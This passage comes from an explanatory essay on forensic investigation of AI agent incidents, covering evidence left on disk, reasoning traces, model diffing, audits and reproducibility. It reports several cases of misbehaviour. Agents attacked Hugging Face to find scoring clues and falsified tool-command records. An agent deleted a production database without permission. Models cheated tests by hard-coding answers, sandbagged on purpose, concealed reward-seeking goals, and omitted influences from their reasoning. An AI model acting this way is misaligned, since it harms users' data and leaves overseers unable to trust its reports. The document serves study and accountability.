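The provider may update or retire a model between the incident and the investigation, often without telling anyone. An investigator who tests the current model is then like an engineer who examines an intact pipe from a later production run. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for version attestation, a verifiable, dated record of which model version and settings produced a given output. They want the record to cover the state of the retrieval store and the servers too.

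A model's name alone is too vague to explain a failure. During Anthropic's routing fault in August 2025, recording the name "Claude Sonnet 4" would have been accurate for every user of that model but would not have helped explain why only some of them got bad answers.

Version attestation could be a signed receipt sent with each answer. The receipt could contain a hash of the model's files and settings, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters them. An investigator could then check whether the model under examination has the same hash as the one that caused the harm. The provider might not have kept the old version, but the investigator would at least know that the model being tested was the wrong one.

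### What one agent left on a disk

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) tested in practice how much evidence an agent leaves behind. They used OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that people run on their own computers. Its owner sends it requests through a messaging service such as Telegram or WhatsApp, and it can send emails, control a browser and run commands. The model it uses for reasoning normally runs on the servers of a company such as Google or Anthropic.

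Gruber and Hilgert first read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it might store data. They then installed it on a simulated computer and made a disk image, which is a complete copy of the disk. They performed one action, such as giving the agent a request, and made another image. A program compared the two images and listed every file that had been created, deleted, renamed or changed, along with any new timestamps. After filtering out the operating system's background activity, they opened the remaining files and compared their contents with what they had typed. They repeated this for a series of actions, from installation onwards.

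Almost all the evidence was in one hidden folder. The most useful files were the session transcripts, which contained the user's messages, the agent's replies, any reasoning the provider supplied, and each tool command with its result. Every entry has an identifier and a pointer to the entry before it, so an investigator can often trace an action back to the request that led to it. Backup copies of the settings show roughly which model and permissions were in force on a given date. When a session is deleted, OpenClaw only renames its transcript.

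The transcripts can still mislead a careless reader. When the agent hands part of a job to a subagent, a temporary helper, the subagent's transcript labels the instructions as coming from a "user". Someone who read only that file might blame the owner for a command that the main agent wrote. Other files link the two sessions and show where the command came from. The transcripts also contain more than the owner saw, because with some models OpenClaw keeps the reasoning and the details of tool commands out of the chat. An investigator judging whether the owner should have noticed a problem has to distinguish what the transcripts recorded from what appeared on the owner's phone.

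OpenClaw writes a runtime log, separate from the transcript, to a temporary folder. Each time it starts, it deletes log files more than 24 hours old. An owner who restarts the assistant two days after an accident, perhaps to see whether it still works, would erase the log of the accident. The log matters because it lists the tools available to the model, which OpenClaw may not record reliably anywhere else. Investigators can also compare it with the transcript. If a tool command appears in the log but not in the transcript, somebody may have edited the transcript.

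OpenClaw also does not store the context window. It assembles one for each request from standing instructions, memory files and the conversation so far, then keeps only those sources, which continue to change. The transcript usually contains the agent's own edits to memory files, so an investigator can work back to the earlier text, but it does not record edits the owner makes in a text editor. In long conversations, OpenClaw replaces older parts of the context window with a summary, which loses detail, though the transcript marks where this happened.

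The reasoning was incomplete because OpenClaw can save only what the model's provider sends. The providers of models such as Claude and Gemini send a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted version that the customer cannot read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from one Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, insightful and comprehensive, but they could not compare them with the full text. A summary that left out the decisive step might therefore have looked just as good.

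In repeated runs, the same request to OpenClaw could leave different evidence. When asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes added a line to a file of recurring tasks. An investigator who finds no scheduled job therefore can't conclude that nobody asked for a reminder. The configuration files and folder layout stayed the same from one run to the next.

The study covers one version of one program on one operating system. Gruber and Hilgert did not examine working memory or network traffic, or check how long the files last in everyday use. They also knew what they had asked the agent to do, which an investigator of a real accident would not. OpenClaw may also leave unusually good evidence. Gruber and Hilgert contrast it with an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's software for building teams of agents. That study recovered no structured record of tool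 commands. AutoGen's developers had begun to phase out its runtime logging. How much evidence survives seems to depend heavily on such choices, which programmers may make without considering future investigations.

### Is a reasoning trace evidence?

Unlike a broken connector, a language model can produce pages of text explaining its actions. Some of this text is the reasoning trace from before an action, and the rest is what the model writes when someone later asks why it acted as it did. Investigators should treat the two differently, and even the trace may leave out important factors.

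Researchers test this by planting an influence and checking whether the trace mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models questions with a built-in bias, such as worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern, or an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The bias changed the models' answers, but their written reasoning did not mention it. Those models wrote out their steps when asked. Developers train later reasoning models to write long traces before they answer, so these models might have done better.

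In 2025 researchers at Anthropic ran a similar experiment on two reasoning models, putting hints into multiple-choice questions and examining the cases in which a model used the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not a sign that the model disclosed the hint. When the Anthropic team trained models in a setting that rewarded exploiting a hint, the models learned to exploit it but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

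Young repeated the hint experiment on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, including a suggestion from the user and an answer in the question's metadata. The rate at which models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied by type of hint, and was only 53.9 per cent for suggestions from users. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

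The exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on judging whether a trace acknowledges a hint, which Young did with pattern-matching software and other language models. In a related test, he found that three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Even so, misjudgement could not plausibly explain the gap between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent.

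If an agent's trace does not mention an influence, that is often only weak evidence that there was none. Suppose an investigator thinks there is an even chance that a sentence planted in an email influenced an agent, then finds that the agent's trace does not mention it. If the trace mentions a proportion *a* of real influences and never reports a false one, the chance that the sentence influenced the agent falls from one half to (1 − *a*)/(2 − *a*). If *a* is 90 per cent, the chance falls to about 9 per cent, and the investigator can probably look elsewhere. If *a* is 25 per cent, it falls only to 43 per cent, so the investigator has learned almost nothing. In a real case nobody knows *a*, because rates from multiple-choice tests may not apply to an agent halfway through a long job.

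A trace that does mention the email is much more useful because it gives the investigator something definite to check. In the EchoLeak case, a trace containing reasoning about where the attacker's text came from would be the best available clue to whether Copilot had mistaken it for a user's request. If the trace didn't mention the text's source, that question would remain open.

Wijk and colleagues used traces to learn why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. The agents mostly wanted clues about how the test would be scored, and did not seem to be looking for a list of answers. Network records could have shown what they took, but probably not why. However, about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained some tool commands that the agents had deliberately falsified, though all the cases the investigators found were small experiments. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*,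 accepts that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in traces and logs, but argues that investigators should treat anything an agent can write as untrusted. That seems right, and it is a reason to prefer records that the agent cannot alter.

A trace is most convincing when the model could not have done the task without writing out the steps, because the necessary work then has to be somewhere in the text. Fewer tasks now meet this condition. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve with no written working. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed problems of about six minutes. In the institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues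 (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. An investigator in 2027 may therefore get less from a trace than Wijk and colleagues did.

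### Apologies and other explanations after the event

The calculations that produced the PocketOS agent's delete command were in accelerator memory, and the chips had almost certainly overwritten them by the time the agent wrote the apology that Crane called a confession. The model would have based its answer on whatever was still in its context window, such as the command, the error and Crane's angry question. If the scaffold had kept the earlier reasoning traces there, the model could have drawn on them too. If the scaffold had dropped them, as Claude Code did by mistake during March and April 2026, the model would have had little more to go on than anyone else reading the transcript.

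An investigator can test whether an agent's apology adds anything to the transcript by giving the same transcript to a different model and asking it to explain the deletion in the first person. If that model produces a similar apology, the original probably adds nothing. Asking the original agent again is less informative, because even ten matching answers would all come from the same model reading the same text.

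A model can mention an influence in its reasoning and then leave it out of its answer. Young searched for words connected with the hints and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers that followed. A word search is crude, because it also counts cases where a model mentions a hint and then dismisses it. The gap is still large, and it suggests that the reasoning is a better place to look for influences than the answer. However, reasoning that comes before an answer does not necessarily shape it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research on models' internal activity in which some models had settled on an answer early and then kept producing reasoning for it.

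Witness testimony is the closest familiar comparison. After the crash in Tempe, data from the car's tablet contradicted the operator's account of what she had been doing. Her statement was still useful because investigators learned from it which devices to examine, and they settled the question with data from those devices.

A model's explanation can be useful in the same way, though it has weaknesses that a human witness's account does not. People usually remember something of what they did, and they seldom admit to a serious fault without reason, because they could lose their job or a lawsuit. An agent doesn't face those risks, so its apology is weaker evidence than a person's. Models are also easily influenced by suggestions. Young cites experiments in which five leading AI assistants all tended to shift towards answers the user had suggested. An investigator should therefore ask an agent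 what it did before suggesting what it did wrong, and should keep the exact wording of every question.

An investigator can look for evidence to test the PocketOS agent's explanation. If the agent guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, a reasoning trace from before the command might contain the guess, and the tool record should show no attempt to check which environment the volume belonged to. Railway's servers also received the command, so their logs could confirm its time and contents without relying on anything the agent wrote.

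## Can a model be examined like a broken part?

The connector from the van had a crack that set it apart from a sound one, but the model behind the PocketOS deletion had no equivalent defect. Other customers were presumably using the same version of Claude Opus 4.6 that day, with the same weights, and sending the delete command did not change those weights. An investigator who compared a copy of a model that did harm with a copy that did not would usually find identical weights.

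An investigator can look for a model's tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Similarly, a chemist can establish that a sound nylon connector will crack when stretched and exposed to acid, without seeing the one that broke. Failure analysis of a model is closer to that kind of materials testing than to the study of a fracture surface, and its findings apply to every copy of the version.

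A model's behaviour alone may reveal a disposition. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) warned that the model was "at times overly agentic" when coding or using a computer, and took risky actions without asking permission. The agent at PocketOS did much the same in April. The warning makes it more plausible that the model contributed to the deletion, but an agent with no such tendency could also have sent the command if it had misread which volume it was deleting. Nor does the warning explain where the tendency came from. Researchers look for its origin in the model's internal calculations or training data, which outside investigators can seldom examine.

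### Comparing two versions

When a model gets worse after an update, its developer can compare it with the earlier version, a method called model diffing. The developer can compare the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, or the activations, the intermediate numbers the model calculates from a particular input.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a method of each kind for studying fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a smaller set of examples. In Watch the Weights, researchers subtract the old weights from the new ones in each layer and find the directions in which the weights changed most. They then flag an input if its activations line up with one of those directions unusually closely, compared with the activations from a set of harmless prompts.

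Researchers compare activations by giving both versions ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning and averaging the differences over the first few tokens. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that an AI agent given these differences could infer the subject of the fine-tuning significantly better than agents that only prompted the model. *Diff Mining* (2026) similarly compares the scores each version assigns to possible next tokens, and lists the tokens that most often show the largest shifts.

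Nobody knows yet which method is most reliable. Researchers tested Watch the Weights by planting hidden triggers in models and counting how many triggered inputs it flagged. They tested the activation method by grading a written description of what the fine-tuning was for, so the two scores can't be compared. Elaborate tools may not be necessary. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) found that a language model asked to describe how two versions behave differently did about as well as a method that examined internal features.

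Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning will nearly always turn up differences, some of which may come from the tool. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses the crosscoder, which researchers train on the activations of both versions to separate shared concepts from those found in only one. In a toy model whose contents researchers already knew, a gap between shared and unshared concepts appeared under one setup and disappeared under another. Researchers also have to establish that fine-tuning caused any real difference they find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a familiar engineering method of introducing the new data and the new model separately, then together, to see which step produces the change.

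Even a perfect comparison of the two versions shows only what the update changed. If the earlier version would also have deleted the database, the comparison would not reveal the cause.

### Tracing behaviour to internal features

A model's activations mix many concepts. To separate them, researchers often train a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers work out what it represents by reading the text that activates it most.

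Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used this technique in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Other researchers had fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers containing insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The OpenAI team produced the same effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

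Wang and colleagues put 44 test questions to GPT-4o before and after the fine-tuning and measured how much each of 2.1 million features changed. They kept the 1,000 that had increased most and tested them by steering, which means adding a feature to a model's activations or subtracting it while the model writes. This left ten features that made the original GPT-4o misbehave when added and reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models when subtracted. The strongest was active mainly on the speech of morally dubious characters, and they called it the "toxic persona" feature.

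They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the imitation because such a character would give bad advice, and the model picks up the character's other habits too. Steering provides much stronger evidence than a correlation would, because adding the feature to an unaltered model is like putting acid on an intact connector. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the explanation. Its researchers extracted the persona before creating any misaligned model, so they could not have fitted it to the misbehaviour afterwards.

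The feature was sensitive enough to rise when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misbehaviour appeared at 25 per cent bad examples for health advice and 75 per cent for code. An investigator could therefore use the feature to detect a problem that ordinary tests miss, but could also find it raised in a model that had not misbehaved.

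Wang and colleagues explain that their case was fairly easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce it readily and had a set of questions that brought it out. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so the feature they were looking for was likely to be among those that changed most. Even in similar experiments, most of the changes can be irrelevant. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that researchers sorted by hand the features that had changed most, and found that the majority concerned things like the layout of a conversation.

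A feature like this describes a tendency, but an investigator often has to explain one output. For that, researchers can draw an attribution graph, which traces how features influenced one another between the input and the output. Anthropic used one to examine a fault that nobody had planted. In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported what a tool had returned. In one test, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a mathematics problem, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer.

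Features related to deception were active, so the researchers suspected a lie. But the graph showed that the model had computed 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool, and that this earlier result had outweighed the tool's. From the transcript alone, the researchers could not have told a lie from a mix-up between two sources, much as the public record of EchoLeak does not show whether Copilot mistook an attacker's text for a user's. The graph is good evidence of where the number came from, but weaker evidence about deception, because the deception features were still active.

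### How readable are single neurons?

A sparse autoencoder only approximates the model under investigation, so an expert for the other side could train a different one and dispute the results. Neurons, the individual units of calculation, are part of the model itself, so both experts would be examining the same thing. But researchers had mostly stopped trying to interpret neurons because one neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things.

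Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers gave up too soon on understanding individual neurons. He splits each neuron into two halves, its positive and negative activations, and estimates that about 90 per cent of the halves in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might have thought its jobs were unrelated. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job.

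*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, supports the same conclusion. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for example, makes the same contribution for inputs that have little in common, promoting the name "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons can describe a model's calculations as compactly as a sparse autoencoder's features.

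According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center was also sceptical, estimating that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings.

The number of neurons is a problem even if each one is readable. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the most active neurons for each token and switched off the others. In one model, keeping about 8 per cent of the tested neurons raised prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the four families compared by size, larger models needed a smaller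 share of their neurons but more neurons per token. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. An agent may write thousands of tokens before a harmful command, so an investigator with an accurate label for every neuron could still have far too many to read.

### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Engineers trace a bad weld to the factory that made it. The nearest equivalent for a model is to find the training examples that gave it a disposition. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, did this with a mathematical estimate of how a model would change if its developer added one more example to the training data. The standard formula is:

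Influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

Here *z* is the training example, θ is the model's weights, and *f* measures the behaviour under investigation, such as the logarithm of the probability that the agent sends a delete command. The loss *L*(*z*, θ) measures how badly the model predicts the example. The gradient, written ∇, lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes. The Hessian *H* measures how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the weights change.

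The rightmost term in the formula is the change in the weights that would make the model better at predicting *z*. The inverse of *H* reduces that change wherever the rest of the data strongly constrains the weights. The gradient of *f* then converts the result into a change in behaviour.

Suppose a model has a single weight, with made-up values of 3 for ∇*f*, 4 for *H* and −2 for ∇*L*. The influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5, which is positive, so more examples like *z* would make the behaviour more likely. If training minimised the average loss over 1,000 examples, one extra copy of *z* would raise *f* by about 1.5/1,000, or 0.0015.

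The full Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For the largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied, which has 52 billion weights, it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so they had to use an approximation. They found that in larger models the influential examples were more abstractly related to the behaviour. But influence fell almost to zero when an example contained the key phrases in the opposite order. A document that names a person and then their job might therefore seem irrelevant to an answer that gives the job first.

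Later results have been discouraging. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that the estimates performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to errors in approximating the Hessian and to fine-tuning that may stop before the weights have settled. More fundamentally, they argue that a change in the weights does not always produce a matching change in behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites other studies in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed training examples or gave them more weight.

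Looking for a single document that caused the behaviour may also be the wrong approach. *Under the Influence* (2026) examined behaviours that plausibly depend on specific examples, yet found that interactions between examples still played a considerable role. The study used only small models and trained each once, although random variation in training can alter the influence scores. A high score is probably best treated as a lead, which the developer can check by retraining without the example. This is practical for a short fine-tuning run but very expensive for a large model trained from scratch.

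### Blind audits

Researchers have tested how well these methods work together by planting a fault in a model and asking people to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from the reward signals used in training, regardless of what its users wanted, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then searched for the objective without knowing what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. The result is encouraging, but it came from one model with one planted fault, and a team cannot repeat the test once it knows the answer.

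Sheshadri and colleagues, who include Marks, replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can repeat the search as often as needed. They implanted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, in separate copies of an open model. They used two methods to implant each behaviour and combined each method with two kinds of training to discourage confession, which made 56 models. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

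| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gets the model to continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gets the model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools did not look inside the model. Steering models towards honesty hurt the agent's performance because the models often made false confessions, and the agent wasted time on them. Sparse autoencoders helped with some behaviours. In one set of models sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8, but two of the tools that only sent prompts raised it to 15. The agent also failed to use good clues. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features for the format of programming problems,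 but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent might do better. But their measure of success was lenient. The agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right, whereas a list of ten possible causes from an investigator would not help a court much.

All of those models were at fault, but an investigator must also be able to clear a model that is not. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included both kinds. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and gave some of the five distracting habits such as double negatives. Another team had 160 person-hours to identify the two underperformers. It found one of them and wrongly flagged all three of the other models. With a further 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified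 two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the underperformers to full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models as well.

Examining individual neurons may make such searches easier. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and report that this helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They too used models with deliberately implanted faults.

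### Faults that nobody planted

The reliance on planted faults is hard to avoid. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes that researchers can measure how well a method traces behaviour to training data only if they already know which examples caused the behaviour, which they don't with real training data. They therefore add harmful examples themselves and check whether the method ranks those examples near the top.

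An investigator has no such answer to check against, and does not know whether the model was at fault. In the £9,000 refund case, every part worked as designed, but an investigator who compared enough features would probably still find some that looked suspicious. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model, while a fault that develops over months of training may be more spread out. But Taylor and colleagues trained their models to fool investigators, so an accidental fault might be easier to spot.

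No published investigation of a harmful incident appears to have established the cause by any of these methods. Anthropic's study of the misreported tool results comes close, but the behaviour occurred in tests before the model was released. OpenAI traced the goblins in ChatGPT, a fault in a product people were using, without reporting any study of the model's features.

OpenAI's staff used Codex to compare training answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. The staff then tracked the words during training and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, which suggested that the habit had spread beyond that personality. They also searched the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5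 and found many mentions of goblins, as well as trolls, ogres and raccoons.

OpenAI could do this because it had the training records and "goblin" is an easy word to count. A tendency to delete things without checking has no comparable word to count. If an investigator suspected that a particular feature caused the PocketOS deletion, the best test would be to rerun the model on the same context window with that feature suppressed and see whether it still sent the command.

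## Can the failure be made to happen again?

Rerunning the PocketOS agent with a feature suppressed would show little unless the agent sometimes sent the delete command again with the feature left alone. Investigators therefore start with a plain replay, running the unchanged system on preserved inputs to see whether the failure recurs. Reproducing software failures was difficult long before language models, and a radiation machine from the 1980s shows how much can depend on doing so.

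### Malfunction 54

The Therac-25 treated cancer with electrons or, for deeper tumours, with X-rays. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), used software for safety checks that an earlier model had made with separate circuits. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs them from lawsuits and regulators' files.

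On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then moved the cursor back up and corrected the entry. The screen showed that the beam was ready. When she started the treatment, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a reading far below the prescribed dose. The machine often paused for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed, and it stopped again. The patient, who had been prescribed 180 rads, died five months later. Simulations later suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads.

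Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly told the hospital that the machine could not overdose a patient. AECL suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction and a second patient received a fatal overdose.

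This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through the accident with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. After much effort they got the message to appear. The fault occurred only when someone edited the entries quickly, as people do after typing hundreds of prescriptions, and Hager had to practise before he could trigger it at will. An AECL engineer rang the next day to say that he couldn't reproduce the error, but he managed it once Hager had told him how fast to type.

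AECL then found the mechanism. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets but checked for edits only at the start. If the operator finished a correction within those eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings, which use roughly 100 times the current of electron treatment.

Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, wondered whether the older Therac-20 had the same bug. He could not reproduce it at first, but he noticed that his machine blew fuses as often as three times a week when a new class of students began using it, and then ran for months without trouble. Students make unusual mistakes and correct them in unusual ways. After two months he found that certain editing sequences blew the fuses, and that the same bug was responsible. The Therac-20 still had its separate protective circuits, so nobody had been hurt.

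Investigators never reproduced the last overdose, at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. After a week of checking the hardware, AECL read the code and found a counter that went from 0 to 255 and then started again. Whenever it reached zero, the software skipped a check on the turntable's position. The operator had apparently pressed a button at that moment. If the timing was random, about one press in 256 would trigger the fault, and a tester who pressed the button 100 times would have a two in three chance of seeing nothing wrong. The hospital's physicist did reproduce the fault's effect by exposing film with the turntable in the suspected position. The result appeared to match film left under the patient by mistake.

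An explanation can do harm if people treat it as settled before anyone has reproduced the failure. After an overdose at Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch but could not make the switch fail. It changed the design anyway and announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. Staff at Yakima cited that figure to explain why they had not recognised an overdose there in December 1985. Leveson and Turner think a software error probably caused the Hamilton accident.

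### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Hager could trigger Malfunction 54 at will once he knew what to type and how fast. An investigator may not be able to reproduce a language model's failure by sending it exactly the same text, because the model can answer the same text differently.

The simplest reason is that the software usually picks each token partly at random. The probability of picking a token is proportional to exp(*s*/*T*), where *s* is the model's score for that token and *T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the higher-scoring token 73 per cent of the time, and at 0.5, 88 per cent of the time. At zero it always picks the highest-scoring token, so the randomness should disappear.

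The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because computers round. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then does the same with the second 4 and ends with 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it reaches 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits but perform vast numbers of additions for every token, so the order can slightly change the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, that can be enough to change which one ranks higher. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the answers may then become very different.

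A model's answer to the same prompt can depend partly on how busy the server is. The server processes several customers' requests together, in a batch, and divides up the sums according to the batch's size, which changes the order of additions. This explanation comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. The paper disputes the common theory that answers vary because the chip's parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order. The same multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gave identical results.

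In its main experiment, the company gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 that he was born in "New York City". That difference is harmless, but a different token in an agent's command could change a storage volume's identifier.

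The company then rewrote the calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new calculations were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with an unoptimised version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one.

### Repeatable answers in 2026

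Engineers soon added the fix to the free programs that many organisations use to run open models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a repeatable mode for one of them, SGLang, with an average slowdown of 34 per cent. Users can also give each request a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, so answers repeat even above temperature zero. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a similar mode, still in beta, for the rival program vLLM.

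Few operators would leave such a mode on all day. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs a repeatable answer can cut the throughput of a whole batch by 56 per cent, which is probably why people use these modes mostly for debugging. That may change, because *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that adds only 4 to 17 per cent to the time per token, whereas the existing modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as the standard settings. *Detent* also reports that changing only the load on a standard SGLang server altered its answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

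"Repeatable" is not always accurate either. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four configurations of the SGLang and vLLM modes. They compared the models' raw scores bit by bit, so a mismatch does not necessarily change the answer's wording. On one small Llama model, three of the four configurations gave identical results in every comparison. On a small Gemma model, all four produced mismatches in every kind of test, including the basic test of running a prompt alone and then in a batch.

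Customers of the big commercial models have less control. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, a guide from 2023, described a seed and a "fingerprint" that identified the server configuration, but warned that answers could occasionally differ even when both matched. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, its current reference page, marks both features as deprecated. Anthropic rejects any request to change the temperature of Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8, so an investigator can't set it to zero.

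A repeatable mode helps an investigator most if it was already on when the failure happened and someone saved the seed. If the investigator switches it on afterwards, the model gives the same answer on every replay with the same seed, and that may not be the answer the customer received. A thousand of these replays count as one observation. To estimate how often the model fails, the investigator has to let the random choices vary.

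### Changed surroundings

Exact arithmetic does not help if the inputs have changed. Since the incident, someone may have edited the retrieval store, the agent's memory may have grown, and the web pages it read may have different content now. Gruber and Hilgert attribute an agent's choice of tools to the model, its environment and the evolving context together, so restoring only one of these may not reproduce the behaviour.

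Without version attestation, an investigator may also miss the hidden routing and provider updates that Dehghantanha and Homayoun list as obstacles to reproducing a failure. Eventually the provider withdraws the model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company announced on 2 June 2026 that it would remove some older image models on 1 December. The next day it announced the end of Agent Builder, a product for building agents, so a scaffold can disappear as well. A lawsuit can easily begin after a six-month notice period has ended, even though six months is generous for a customer who has to switch models.

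### How many replays are enough?

If a failure happens only sometimes, an investigator learns almost nothing from a single replay that goes well. Suppose the failure occurs in one run in 1,000. The chance that *n* independent runs all go well is 0.999ⁿ, which is still 37 per cent after 1,000 runs. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once, the investigator needs 2,995 runs (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, rounded up).

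| How often the failure occurs | Replays for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 run in 10 | 29 |
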